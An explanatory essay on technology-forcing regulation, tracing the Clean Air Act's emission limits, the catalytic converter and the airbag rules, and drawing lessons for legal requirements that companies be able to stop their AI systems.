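# Technology-forcing regulation and AI stop requirements

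## What is technology-forcing regulation?

Technology-forcing regulation sets a standard that nobody can yet meet and gives firms until a later date to invent what they need to comply. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut exhaust emissions by 90% within about five years and led to the catalytic converter. *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2018) describes the Act as a model for later environmental laws in the United States and elsewhere.

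Lawmakers have begun to write requirements that companies be able to stop their AI systems. Probably no one knows how to do this for some systems in some circumstances. A law that requires a reliable way to stop AI systems might lead companies to develop one, or companies might just write up procedures and carry on as before.

A stop requirement is a legal duty to be able to halt, suspend or restrict an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to create such a duty. What "stopping" means depends on how the system runs. An AI model is mostly a very large set of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. Running a trained model to produce outputs or actions is called inference. If a company halts inference on its own computers, copies of the weights that others are running are unaffected. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out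 a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, so halting one may leave a task half finished.

### Three levels of strictness

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines technology forcing as a strategy in which a regulator mandates a standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that firms bear costs that would otherwise fall on other people. To see how this differs from ordinary regulation, suppose a country has fifty paint factories that release solvent vapour into the air. No factory releases more than 10 grams per litre of paint. The cleanest releases 4 grams, and nobody in the world has done better.

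A limit of 10 grams is a codifying rule, which requires what the regulated firms already do. It keeps existing factories from getting worse and binds newcomers, but nobody has to change anything on the day it takes effect. A limit of 4 grams is a technology-based standard, which requires what the best existing technology already achieves. Forty-nine owners must buy or copy what the fiftieth has. Wagner explains in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* that regulators who write such standards first find out what available technology can do and only then choose the number. A limit of 1 gram that takes effect in five years is a technology-forcing standard. No available technology can meet it when the government makes the rule, and firms have until the deadline to find something that can.

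*Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) distinguishes innovation from diffusion, the spread of technology that someone has already developed. The 4-gram limit promotes diffusion, which can be very valuable. *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (McGarity, 1994) credits the technology-based rules of America's 1972 water pollution law with tremendous cuts in industrial discharges, even though firms met most of the rules by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe. Technology-forcing is meant for cases where even the cleanest existing plant pollutes too much.

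A rule can also change category without a change in wording. Once one factory meets the 1-gram limit, the limit becomes a technology-based standard for the other forty-nine.

### Results and devices

All three solvent limits are performance standards, which fix a measured result and leave the method to the firm. The government could instead write a design standard, which prescribes a particular device or method, such as a carbon filter on every vent. The choice between the two is independent of how strict the rule is. A rule requiring the filter codifies existing practice if every factory already has one, but it forces technology if the filter exists only as a laboratory prototype.

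Technology-forcing regulation usually takes the form of a performance standard, because a regulator can hardly prescribe a device that nobody has invented. In the 1970 Act, for example, Congress set emission limits and left firms free to develop or license whatever would meet them (Johnson 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*). *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation* (Hart 2018), a review of the research, reports international comparisons in which performance standards stimulated invention more than other designs did. But it also describes the American fuel economy standards of the 1990s and 2000s, which were performance standards so loose that carmakers used better engines to sell heavier and more powerful cars rather than to save fuel.

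For AI, a rule requiring a system to halt within a stated number of seconds would be a performance standard, and a rule requiring a particular switch would be a design standard. Either kind could require something companies can already do or something they cannot yet do.

### The Clean Air Act and the Supreme Court

Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine opened the Senate's debate on its clean air bill on 21 September 1970. His speech, in the Congressional Record (1970), plainly sets out the philosophy of technology-forcing. He said that feasibility tests in earlier law had produced inadequate standards for cars, and that Congress should establish what public health required, even if industry then had to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". He cited as precedents a nineteenth-century English law against chemical fumes, the aircraft production of the Second World War and the moon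 landing. The last two are weak precedents because the government was paying for both, while cleaner exhaust had no such customer.

Four days earlier E. N. Cole of General Motors had written to Muskie that the company did not have the technological capability to build production cars to the 1975 limits. Senator Robert Griffin of Michigan, who thought Muskie had quoted Cole out of context, had the whole letter printed in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970). In the full letter, Cole's claim is more qualified. General Motors had experimental engines with very low emissions in its laboratories, but it did not have a way to build millions of them that would last for 50,000 miles in customers' hands, as the bill required. So it is not always clear whether a technology counts as "available", and a standard can force the step from prototype to mass production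 as well as from nothing to prototype. The 50,000-mile requirement also makes in-use testing relevant, which is the testing of products after sale under the conditions in which people use them.

The bill's supporters admitted that they were guessing about whether carmakers could meet the deadline. In a newspaper article that Muskie placed in the Congressional Record (1970) after the Senate passed the bill 73 to 0, the Kentucky Republican John Sherman Cooper doubted that anyone knew. He still wanted fixed standards, because he thought the companies would not make their maximum effort without them. According to the same article, when a federal official asked for "a reasonable time", Thomas Eagleton of Missouri replied that he was trying to "force the state of the art".

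The bill included a suspension clause, a provision that lets a regulator postpone a standard after making stated findings. It allowed a one-year delay if a manufacturer could show both that compliance was impossible and that it had tried in good faith. Muskie would have preferred to let Congress decide on any delay.

A utility in Missouri, Eagleton's own state, brought the idea before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The case concerned a part of the Act that dealt with outdoor air rather than cars. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits on pollutants in the air, and each state wrote a plan to meet the health-based limits within three years. Missouri's plan restricted sulphur dioxide. Union Electric, which ran three coal-fired power stations around St. Louis, said it could not comply. It claimed that low-sulphur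 coal had become scarce, that nobody had devised reliable equipment for removing the gas, and that the unreliable equipment available would cost more than $500 million to install and over $120 million a year to finance and run. The company asked the courts to set aside the EPA's approval of the plan.

The Court unanimously refused. Justice Thurgood Marshall, borrowing a phrase from a decision of the year before, wrote that the Act's requirements had a "technology-forcing character", meaning that Congress intended them to make polluters develop devices that might look infeasible at the time. Neither the EPA nor a court reviewing the EPA's approval could therefore reject a state plan as infeasible. The Congressional Research Service's *Key Historical Court Decisions Shaping EPA's Program Under the Clean Air Act* (2014) attributes the holding to Congress having left feasibility off the list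 of requirements for a state plan. Marshall added in a footnote that no plan is literally infeasible, since a polluter can always shut down.

The holding is narrower than that footnote implies. It barred firms only from using infeasibility to overturn a plan before anyone had tried it. A firm could still argue impossibility to the state while officials were drafting the plan, or ask for a variance, a temporary exemption that Union Electric had obtained for each of its plants. A governor could seek a postponement, and the EPA could consider the difficulty when setting a timetable for a violator.

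Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the reading of the statute but disliked the result. In a concurrence joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, he argued that cutting off a city's electricity might hurt public health more than the sulphur dioxide would, and said he could not believe anyone would allow it. He was probably right, which is a problem for technology-forcing regulation because a firm that doesn't believe it will be shut down has less reason to hurry. In March 1978, the company was still contesting the EPA's enforcement of its limits in *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1978), before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri.

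### Forcing by ban

In 1994 McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, judged the Clean Air Act less favorably than the Court had. He argues that the Act lost its power to force technology as states failed to impose strict limits and firms realized that the EPA would extend or ignore deadlines. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* lists similar problems from the Act's first years: missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement delayed in court.

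For some problems, McGarity recommends radical technology-forcing, which means banning or phasing out a product or activity even when no good substitute exists yet. His best example is mirex, an insecticide that the Department of Agriculture sprayed from aircraft over the southern states to kill fire ants. Mirex caused cancer in laboratory mice, and a survey found it in the body fat of many people in the sprayed states. The only other registered fire-ant killer was itself facing cancellation. The EPA and the other parties nevertheless agreed to phase mirex out over two years, and well within that time four companies applied to register substitutes. There had been no market for an alternative while the government was giving mirex away. However, the sole manufacturer had already decided to leave the pesticide business, so nobody with much to lose was defending the product.

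McGarity acknowledges that bans have limits. They suit harms with a single cause, but they are reckless where society could not cope if no substitute emerged, which is why Congress never risked banning the internal combustion engine. Exemptions can also create groups with an interest in defending them. When the EPA exempted small refiners from its early limits on lead in petrol, a small industry of fuel blenders grew up to exploit the exemption. In 1991, a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on most asbestos products because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

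### Arguments for and against forcing

The economic argument for forcing is that firms left to themselves invest too little in research on preventing harm that their customers don't feel. In Hart's example, a steelworks dumps its waste into a pond for free, which keeps its costs down while others bear the damage. Buyers will not usually pay to prevent that damage. Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, said in 1970 that individual consumers would not choose to spend more on a cleaner car, so regulation had to shape the market. A technology-based rule can discourage research further, since the paint-maker who proves that 1 gram is possible gives the government evidence for a stricter limit.

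The same argument applies to AI if customers choose models for their ability and price while other people bear much of the harm from a system that nobody can stop.

Firms also know more than regulators about what is feasible, and they have reasons to slant what they disclose. Hart likens rule-making to a negotiation in which industry gains leverage when costs look high. Sometimes no one knows what is feasible. *Establishing the State of the Art* describes an information vacuum about emission controls in the early 1970s, after a 1969 consent decree barred carmakers from sharing their research. If regulators may require only what they can prove feasible, they depend on firms for the proof. A forcing standard shifts the burden to firms, which must try to comply before they can credibly claim that they can't. Later assessments have sometimes contradicted early claims of infeasibility. By June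 1973, the acting head of the EPA judged the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits technologically feasible, in a letter Muskie quoted in the Congressional Record.

But a regulator who doesn't know what is feasible may also choose a target that nobody can reach, or that firms can reach only at an absurd cost. Hart's example is California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule, which prompted a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development, and had to be scaled back by the state. Attractive electric cars did eventually arrive, so the mistake may have been mostly in the deadline. Kramer, in *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments*, reports another complaint, that forcing is "all-or-nothing" because a power station must either develop the technology or close.

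According to Hart, smokestack scrubbers, which remove sulphur from flue gas, proved inexpensive, although the industry had predicted bankruptcies. The EPA had helped by sharing the cost of three pilot plants. Johnson dates commercially viable scrubbers to around 1980, about five years after Missouri's target date. Union Electric may well have been right about what it could buy in 1974, but it underestimated what engineers could develop.

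Defenders of technology-forcing can answer the worry about impossible targets with suspension clauses and gradual deadlines. These help, but each also weakens the reason to hurry, and an official who is told a target is impossible may know little more than when the standard was set. Powell's worry about St. Louis applies to AI too, because halting a system that many people depend on does harm of its own. That is a reason to want a graduated stop, with steps short of full shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or suspending some users.

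### Compliance on paper

A rule can also fail through paper compliance, which neither side of the argument over feasibility fully accounts for. Paper compliance is meeting the letter of a rule, or passing its test, without providing the protection the rule was meant to secure. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a notorious example. They carried defeat devices, which are parts or programs that make a product perform better in the official test than in ordinary use.

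Complying without inventing anything differs from paper compliance, which gives the public neither new technology nor protection. When Congress gave power stations tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990, many plants complied by burning lower-sulphur coal from the western states, as Hart notes. They developed no new technology, but they emitted less sulphur dioxide, so the public got the protection it was owed.

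Under a stop requirement, a company could keep a shutdown plan on file and show it to any inspector who asks without ever learning whether it works, because the plan may go unused for years. Cars, by contrast, emit exhaust every time someone drives them. The obvious check is a stop drill, in which the company practices stopping a running AI system and records the result. However, a drill under easy conditions would not show that the system can be stopped under harder ones.

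## How did emission limits produce the catalytic converter?

Companies had been working on the catalytic converter since the 1950s, although it is the usual example of a device that regulation forced into being. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, traces its history for the US Department of Transportation. In 1955 the main American carmakers formed a joint committee to study air pollution from cars. Two years later, the committee's researchers described catalysts, which speed up a chemical reaction without being changed by it, as the most promising way to remove unburned fuel from exhaust. But they warned the "casual reader" not to expect one on a car soon.

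### California moves first

A 1963 California law let the state require exhaust controls on all new cars within a year of certifying that practical devices were available at a reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from teams of independent suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own devices in the 1966 model year.

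Chrysler adjusted the carburettor and the spark timing, while General Motors, Ford and American Motors made similar changes and added an air pump. None of the carmakers' devices used a catalyst. Chrysler's system was cheaper than the suppliers' devices, and the other carmakers' systems cost about the same as the suppliers'.

This rule was technology-based because the duty began only after someone had shown that a device worked. Within five months, competition from the suppliers led the carmakers to move their date forward by a year. But the limits were loose enough that the carmakers could meet them by adjusting their engines, so they did not need to buy anything from the companies whose inventions had triggered the rule.

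In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973), an appeals court opinion on the 1970 Act, mentions the suit as part of the Act's background. The companies settled that year through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce, which left the charge unproven. Carmakers might have wanted an agreement to delay because, if no company gets ahead, regulators can't point to the leader and ask why the others haven't caught up. The ban on shared research that Vinsel describes meant that each company had to find its own way to comply. Within a few years they were contradicting one another in public.

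### What the 1970 Act required

In December 1970, Congress required 90% cuts in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from the 1970 limits, starting with model year 1975, and in nitrogen oxides starting with model year 1976. The new limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, and a car had to meet them for 50,000 miles. Cars without emission controls had emitted about 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, so the Act required cuts of roughly 95% from uncontrolled levels for those two pollutants.

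A car model that failed certification could not be sold, so in theory the EPA could shut down the industry by refusing to certify its cars.

As enacted, the one-year suspension clause gave the head of the EPA 60 days to decide and required four findings. The company had to have tried in good faith and established that effective technology was not available in time. The delay had to be essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. Neither a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information the EPA had could indicate that the technology was available.

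### How the converter works

Burning fuel completely produces carbon dioxide and water, but a real engine leaves some fuel unburned, as hydrocarbons, and some partly burned, as carbon monoxide. The heat of combustion also makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. Cleaning the exhaust is difficult because hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide must gain oxygen to become harmless, while nitrogen oxides must lose it.

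An oxidation catalyst deals only with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Exhaust flows through a metal can containing ceramic pellets or a ceramic honeycomb with a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal. On the hot surface, hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water, and carbon monoxide reacts with it to form carbon dioxide:

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

Nitrogen oxides passed through the early catalytic converters, so carmakers in the mid-1970s reduced these emissions inside the engine by feeding some of the exhaust back into the cylinders and delaying the spark. Both methods lower the combustion temperature, but they also reduce fuel economy and performance.

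A three-way catalyst also contains rhodium, a metal related to platinum, which helps nitrogen oxides give up their oxygen to carbon monoxide:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

A three-way catalyst removes carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides efficiently only when the engine takes in around 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air, the carbon monoxide reacts with the spare oxygen and the nitrogen oxides stay in the exhaust. With less, the nitrogen oxides break down but hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide come out of the tailpipe. To hold the ratio, the car needs an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that reads it and corrects the fuel supply while the engine runs.

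Both kinds of catalyst also need unleaded petrol, because lead in the exhaust poisons the metal surface. The 1957 researchers thought it more practical to invent a catalyst that could tolerate lead than to keep lead out of the exhaust. The EPA instead prescribed lower lead levels in the fuel for 1975 cars. So the limit on cars worked only alongside a second rule, which applied to the oil industry.

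### The argument over what was available

Volvo applied for the first suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within weeks. The EPA held hearings in April and subpoenaed other carmakers and makers of emission controls. It collected data on 500 test cars, only one of which had met the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. None had run for 50,000 miles.

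The carmakers said that no technology was ready for mass production. Engelhard Minerals and Chemicals, which was developing a converter with its customer Ford, disagreed. Engelhard had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the limits and saw no reason why it could not last for 50,000. Ford replied that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil, neither of which drivers would be able to buy in 1975. Later in 1972 Engelhard announced a successful 50,000-mile run. Ford repeated its objection and added that Engelhard had not followed the official driving cycle. Ford's objection about the petrol was valid, but the government could address it.

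Catalyst makers risked losing business when they contradicted the carmakers. Engelhard told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, while Chrysler said its reasons were economic. Dexter argues that catalyst makers could challenge the carmakers because they sold no other car parts and stood to gain a huge market. Their testimony gave the EPA expertise from companies with an interest in disputing the carmakers' claims. A regulator enforcing an AI stop requirement would lack that help if only the AI companies knew how to build a way to stop their systems.

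William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused all five applications on 12 May 1972. Since almost no car had passed, his decision rested on a forecast. For most companies, his staff took a test car's emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a factor for deterioration over 50,000 miles. They then adjusted the result for leaded fuel, for differences between prototypes and production cars, and for one replacement of the catalyst. General Motors had no test cars with the type of converter that the EPA thought best, so the staff took cars with no converter and calculated what they would emit with Engelhard's. The National Academy of Sciences had reported that the technology was not available "at this time", though it thought the larger companies might manage it under certain conditions, such as low-lead fuel and catalyst replacement.

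### A wrong refusal or a wrong delay

The four American applicants challenged the refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled in February 1973. Judge Harold Leventhal rejected the carmakers' claim that the technology already had to exist when they applied. The EPA could count on progress before production began, if it had good reasons for its forecast. He doubted that its reasons were good enough here, particularly for General Motors.

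His opinion then compared two possible mistakes. The EPA might refuse a delay and find in 1975 that companies could not comply, or grant one and find that they could have. George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had argued that the EPA should prefer to risk wrongly refusing a delay, because it could correct that mistake later by relaxing the standard. A wrongly granted delay would be hard to undo once companies had relied on it.

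Leventhal thought Allen had overlooked how relaxing a limit late hurts the company that is ahead. Suppose Ford equips its factories to meet the strict limit and General Motors fails. The EPA won't close General Motors, so it relaxes the limit for everyone. Ford is now selling cars that cost more than its competitor's and, as engineers then believed, accelerate worse and burn more fuel. Ford would have done better to fall behind, so a company that expects this has a reason not to try very hard to meet the limit.

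Leventhal also thought that a year's delay would do little environmental harm. The 1974 limits already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. If strict limits made new cars expensive and unpleasant to drive, people might keep their old ones and total emissions could rise. Wrongly refusing the delay could cause grave economic damage, since about one American job in seven depended on car production. He concluded that this was a greater risk than wrongly granting it. ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) reports that the court still declined to order a suspension and that Ruckelshaus had to decide again.

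I think Leventhal was right that relaxing the limits late punishes the company that is ahead in meeting them, but his assumption that cleaner cars would drive worse soon looked doubtful. Later in 1973, General Motors told Congress that converters would save enough fuel to pay for their $150 price. With a catalyst to clean the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again.

### A trial in California

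Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March and announced his decision on 11 April. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints it in full. He found that the technology had improved impressively in eleven months. Six cars from General Motors' latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the 1975 limits while two more came close. Models that made up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass certification.

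Ruckelshaus was now mainly worried about manufacturing. The industry would have to make more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and nobody had experience making them on that scale. Carmakers had an obvious interest in predicting trouble, and he said he might well have discounted their warnings if they had been the only ones. But two makers of catalyst components, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, also expected problems, even though they stood to lose sales from a delay.

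Ruckelshaus therefore granted the extra year for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and set two interim standards. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, had to meet limits that he expected would require a catalyst on every car. Elsewhere the limits were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, about half of what the 1974 rules allowed, and he expected most models to meet them without catalysts. All the carmakers would thus learn to mass-produce converters without a whole year's output depending on them. Both were formally performance standards, but Ruckelshaus chose the Californian limits with the catalytic converter in mind.

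The companies used more catalysts than he had expected. General Motors put them on all its 1975 cars, including small ones that could have met the limits without them. Ford fitted them to 70% of its cars and Chrysler to 75%, while American Motors, whose cars were lighter, fitted them to a third. General Motors wanted catalysts because its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American maker and because, by one estimate, it had already spent about $215 million developing converters. *Business Week* reported in 1973 that the company planned to fit some catalysts even if Congress froze the limits. General Motors, the largest carmaker, had resisted the deadline but now defended the technology, which hurt Ford and Chrysler when they asked Congress for weaker standards.

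### Honda and Volvo

Ford and Chrysler also had to explain how Honda had met the original 1975 limits without a converter. The EPA certified in December 1972 that a four-cylinder Honda engine had done so. Its stratified-charge design keeps a fuel-rich mixture at the top of the cylinder and a thinner one below, so that the fuel burns more completely. Ford and Chrysler had both bought licences to make the engine.

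Honda showed that a carmaker could meet the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits, but not that the whole industry could do so by 1975. Ruckelshaus found that engines like Honda's could meet only a fraction of the demand by then. Honda's engine and a "lean-burn" engine that Chrysler hoped would let it avoid catalysts also had trouble with the strictest nitrogen oxide limits, because hot, complete combustion produces more nitrogen oxides.

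Carmakers needed the three-way catalyst to meet the nitrogen oxide limit. Universal Oil Products, another catalyst supplier, had proposed one in 1973, but in early 1975 General Motors' vice president for environmental affairs was still calling it "a theoretical possibility". On 2 June 1976 California's air regulator announced that Volvo had made it work. Four test cars averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. They also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos on sale in the other states, because they did not need to recirculate exhaust or delay the spark.

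Volvo had been the first company to ask for a suspension in 1972, but its car now undermined the case for more delay. It had bought most of the technology from other companies. Engelhard supplied the catalyst, and the German firm Robert Bosch supplied the oxygen sensor and the fuel injection. According to Dexter, Volvo hoped better engineering would protect its American sales, because Swedish wages and a rising krona were making its cars expensive there.

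American carmakers objected that the three-way system's sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. The catalyst used one part rhodium to five parts platinum, whereas the ore contains one to nineteen, so mass production might exhaust the rhodium supply. The system also required costly fuel injection and might not work well on larger engines. These were reasonable doubts about a system that had passed on one four-cylinder model. But Ford and General Motors began selling three-way systems in California in the 1978 model year, using a new carburettor instead of fuel injection, and by 1980 carmakers had fitted them to six- and eight-cylinder cars.

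### How late the limits were

The 1973 suspension was the first of several delays. In 1974 Congress moved the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to model year 1977. In early 1975 the EPA added another year because it feared that catalysts would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, which they turned out not to do. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 then set dates between those California's regulator had recommended after the Volvo test and those the industry wanted.

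| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 Act (grams per mile) | Original model year | A car that met it | Model year the limit applied nationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Honda, December 1972 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Honda, December 1972 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Volvo, June 1976 | 1994 (1.0 from 1981) |

The carbon monoxide date comes from *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007), while Dexter gives 1982. The 1994 date for nitrogen oxides follows from that paper's account of the 1990 amendments, which required a 60% cut from 1.0 gram.

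Every limit therefore took effect at least five years late, and the nitrogen oxides limit was 18 years late. A lack of technology can't explain all of the delay, because for each pollutant a car had met the limit years before the law required every car to meet it. Manufacturers needed some of that time to go from one compliant model to millions of cars, and lobbying also contributed to the delay. The delays did less damage than the table suggests because the interim limits were also strict. From 1975, those limits kept hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide more than 80% below the level of an uncontrolled car.

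### What the patents show

If the 1970 Act forced companies to invent, they should have applied for more patents when the limits became stricter and fewer when Congress relaxed them. Lee and colleagues tested this with 2,098 American patents on car emission control that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. They found these patents by searching abstracts for words such as "catalytic converter" and "exhausts", checking the results against patent classes, and reading the abstracts to discard irrelevant inventions.

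They measured the strictness of regulation by the estimated cost of the control devices that cars needed. They used a negative binomial regression, which is suited to counts, to test whether patenting in each of seven periods rose with that cost in the previous year or over the previous three years. Their controls included the total number of car patents, in case carmakers were patenting more of everything.

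Patenting rose as emission limits became stricter in 1970–73 and again in 1990–93, around the two most demanding laws. The effect was larger in the 1970s, and it appeared for both carmakers and suppliers. In 1978–81 the relationship was weakly negative. Patenting had been falling since the mid-1970s and stayed below fifty patents a year until the late 1980s, when stricter rules were coming. The journal version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), also reports that both groups of firms introduced more advanced controls.

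The 2007 paper also tested whether American rules made American firms more inventive than foreign ones. Once the researchers controlled for foreign patents, only the early 1970s effect remained. Even that effect fits poorly with the history, because Swedish companies were the first to sell the three-way system, though their catalyst came from an American supplier.

This is decent evidence that the limits affected research, but it doesn't show how much research would have happened without them. The data begin in 1970, the year Congress acted, so there is no earlier period to compare. The measure of strictness is also weak for the second surge, because the researchers assumed that the cost of devices stayed constant from 1984 until 1994. Patents may also have fallen after 1975 partly because engineers had solved the main problem. Patent counts also give little information about how companies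 did the research. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) examines how carmakers and suppliers organized it under uncertainty.

### How much did the law force?

The oxidation catalyst existed before the Act. Universal Oil Products began its research in 1957 and Engelhard in 1964, the year California certified three catalysts. Yet carmakers sold no cars with them for another decade. Johnson's account suggests that buyers would not pay extra for catalysts and that looser limits let carmakers get by with engine adjustments. A cabinet secretary told Congress in 1967 that emission technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand".

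The Act forced the industry to turn a promising device into a dependable one. In spring 1972, no test car had run for 50,000 miles. By March 1973, three General Motors cars had done so within the limits. Suppliers could probably have made a durable catalyst without the law, but they would have had no buyers and no unleaded petrol for the cars fitted with it.

The three-way system is stronger evidence that regulation forced new technology. Chemists already knew that rhodium could break down nitrogen oxides, and Bosch had developed electronic fuel injection, which Volvo and Saab were using on some production cars. But Dexter finds that serious work on the whole system apparently began in the early 1970s, when the new limits made it necessary and electronics were becoming cheap. The system was first sold in California, which had set its own strict limits for 1977. If Congress had required only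 what engine adjustments could achieve, carmakers would have had little reason to control the fuel with a sensor and a computer. Computers later did more than control emissions. Equitable Growth (2016) describes how engineers in the 1980s and 1990s used them to optimize combustion, until the car had become "a computer with an engine and wheels".

The Act did not force the more radical change some of its supporters had hoped for. Leventhal concluded from its legislative history that Congress expected carmakers to study new types of engine. But carmakers had billions of dollars invested in the existing engine, so most of their research went into cleaning up its exhaust. Honda's engine and Chrysler's lean-burn design never spread beyond the companies that developed them.

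## Why did vehicle safety rules meet more resistance?

American carmakers fought the emission limits and, at the same time, safety rules that required devices they could not yet mass-produce. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe the two cases as close to an ideal natural experiment, because from 1970 the same companies faced two new federal agencies with deadlines only a few years away. The original carbon monoxide limit finally applied nationwide in 1981, but that same year the government repealed its most ambitious safety rule, whose main requirement had never taken effect.

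The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the safety rules under a 1966 law. In that law, Congress required the Secretary of Transportation to set standards that were practicable, met the need for safety and were stated in objective terms, but it left the numerical targets and dates to officials.

### Protection for people who do nothing

Standard 208, issued in 1967, required seat belts in new cars. Belts work very well when worn. A Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents found no deaths below 60 miles per hour among people wearing both a lap belt and a shoulder belt. But in the early 1970s only 20 to 30% of Americans used their lap belts, and 1 to 5% used both.

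In July 1969 the government therefore proposed to require passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything, with the airbag in mind. A sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash and releases gas into a bag, which cushions the person and then deflates, all in less than half a second.

The rule was formally a performance standard. When a car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, the forces on a dummy inside had to stay below set limits. Carmakers objected that NHTSA had chosen the limits with airbags in mind and that nothing else could meet them. Over the next fifteen years, the deadline for passive protection moved repeatedly.

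| Year of decision | Decision | When passive protection was due |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | First proposal | January 1972 |
| 1970 | Final rule | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all seats |
| 1972 | Amendment allowing a belt interlock in the meantime | August 1975 |
| 1975 | Extension | August 1976 |
| 1976 | Suspension | No date |
| 1977 | New rule | Model years 1982 to 1984, large cars first |
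| 1981 | Repeal | No date |
| 1984 | New rule after a Supreme Court decision | Phase-in from September 1986 |

### The two holdings of Chrysler

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, arguing that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. The court rejected that argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (Peck, 1972). The carmakers' trade association had asked Congress to tie safety standards to the industry's pace of innovation, and a House committee had refused. The committee had also told officials to consider the industry's technological ability to meet a standard, which would be unnecessary if they could require only existing devices. The court concluded that NHTSA could set standards that companies could meet only by spending more on research. The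 agency could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, and if a device still needed work as the deadline approached, the agency should reconsider the date or even the whole project.

The carmakers won their challenge to the crash-test dummy. NHTSA had adopted a specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, although the society's own subcommittee regarded it as only a guide. The specification allowed a dummy's neck to be very stiff or very flexible, and the construction of its head and chest could also vary, so two dummies that met it could give different readings in the same crash.

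Peck held that a test is objective only if it gives identical results under identical conditions and if passing depends on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. NHTSA had offered not to penalize a company whose own tests showed compliance when the agency's did not, if the dummies caused the difference. Peck called this offer "illusory" because officials would still have to judge whether the dummies had caused it. He concluded that the government could make a company develop a new safety device but could not also make it develop the test for that device. The court told NHTSA to write a better specification and then allow a reasonable time before requiring passive restraints.

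Judge William Miller, who dissented on this point, thought the ruling would indefinitely postpone a promising device, the airbag. He read "objective" to mean only measurable, and thought NHTSA could require carmakers to help refine the test while they developed the airbag. The majority had the better argument about fairness, since an engineer can't design a car to pass if the result depends on which dummy the inspector uses. But Miller was right to expect a delay. NHTSA later wrote to Senator Warren Magnuson that the ruling had made the dummy the agency's principal focus.

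### The car that would not start

The 1972 amendment let carmakers install seat belts with an ignition interlock instead of airbags in cars built between August 1973 and August 1975. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passengers had buckled up. Most carmakers chose this option, including Ford, which had postponed its airbags in favor of the interlock.

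Drivers hated the seat belt interlock. *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (White, 1983) recounts that in 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring the interlock or even accepting it as a way to comply. The ban also covered buzzers that sounded continuously until people fastened their belts. Congress gave itself a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than belts, so anger about the interlock also exposed airbag rules to a veto.

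The interlock needed far less invention than the airbag, and it could have saved many lives by making people wear the seat belts they already had. But drivers encountered it at the start of every trip, whereas they could forget that their car had a catalytic converter. An AI stop requirement could provoke similar resistance if it often interrupted harmless use.

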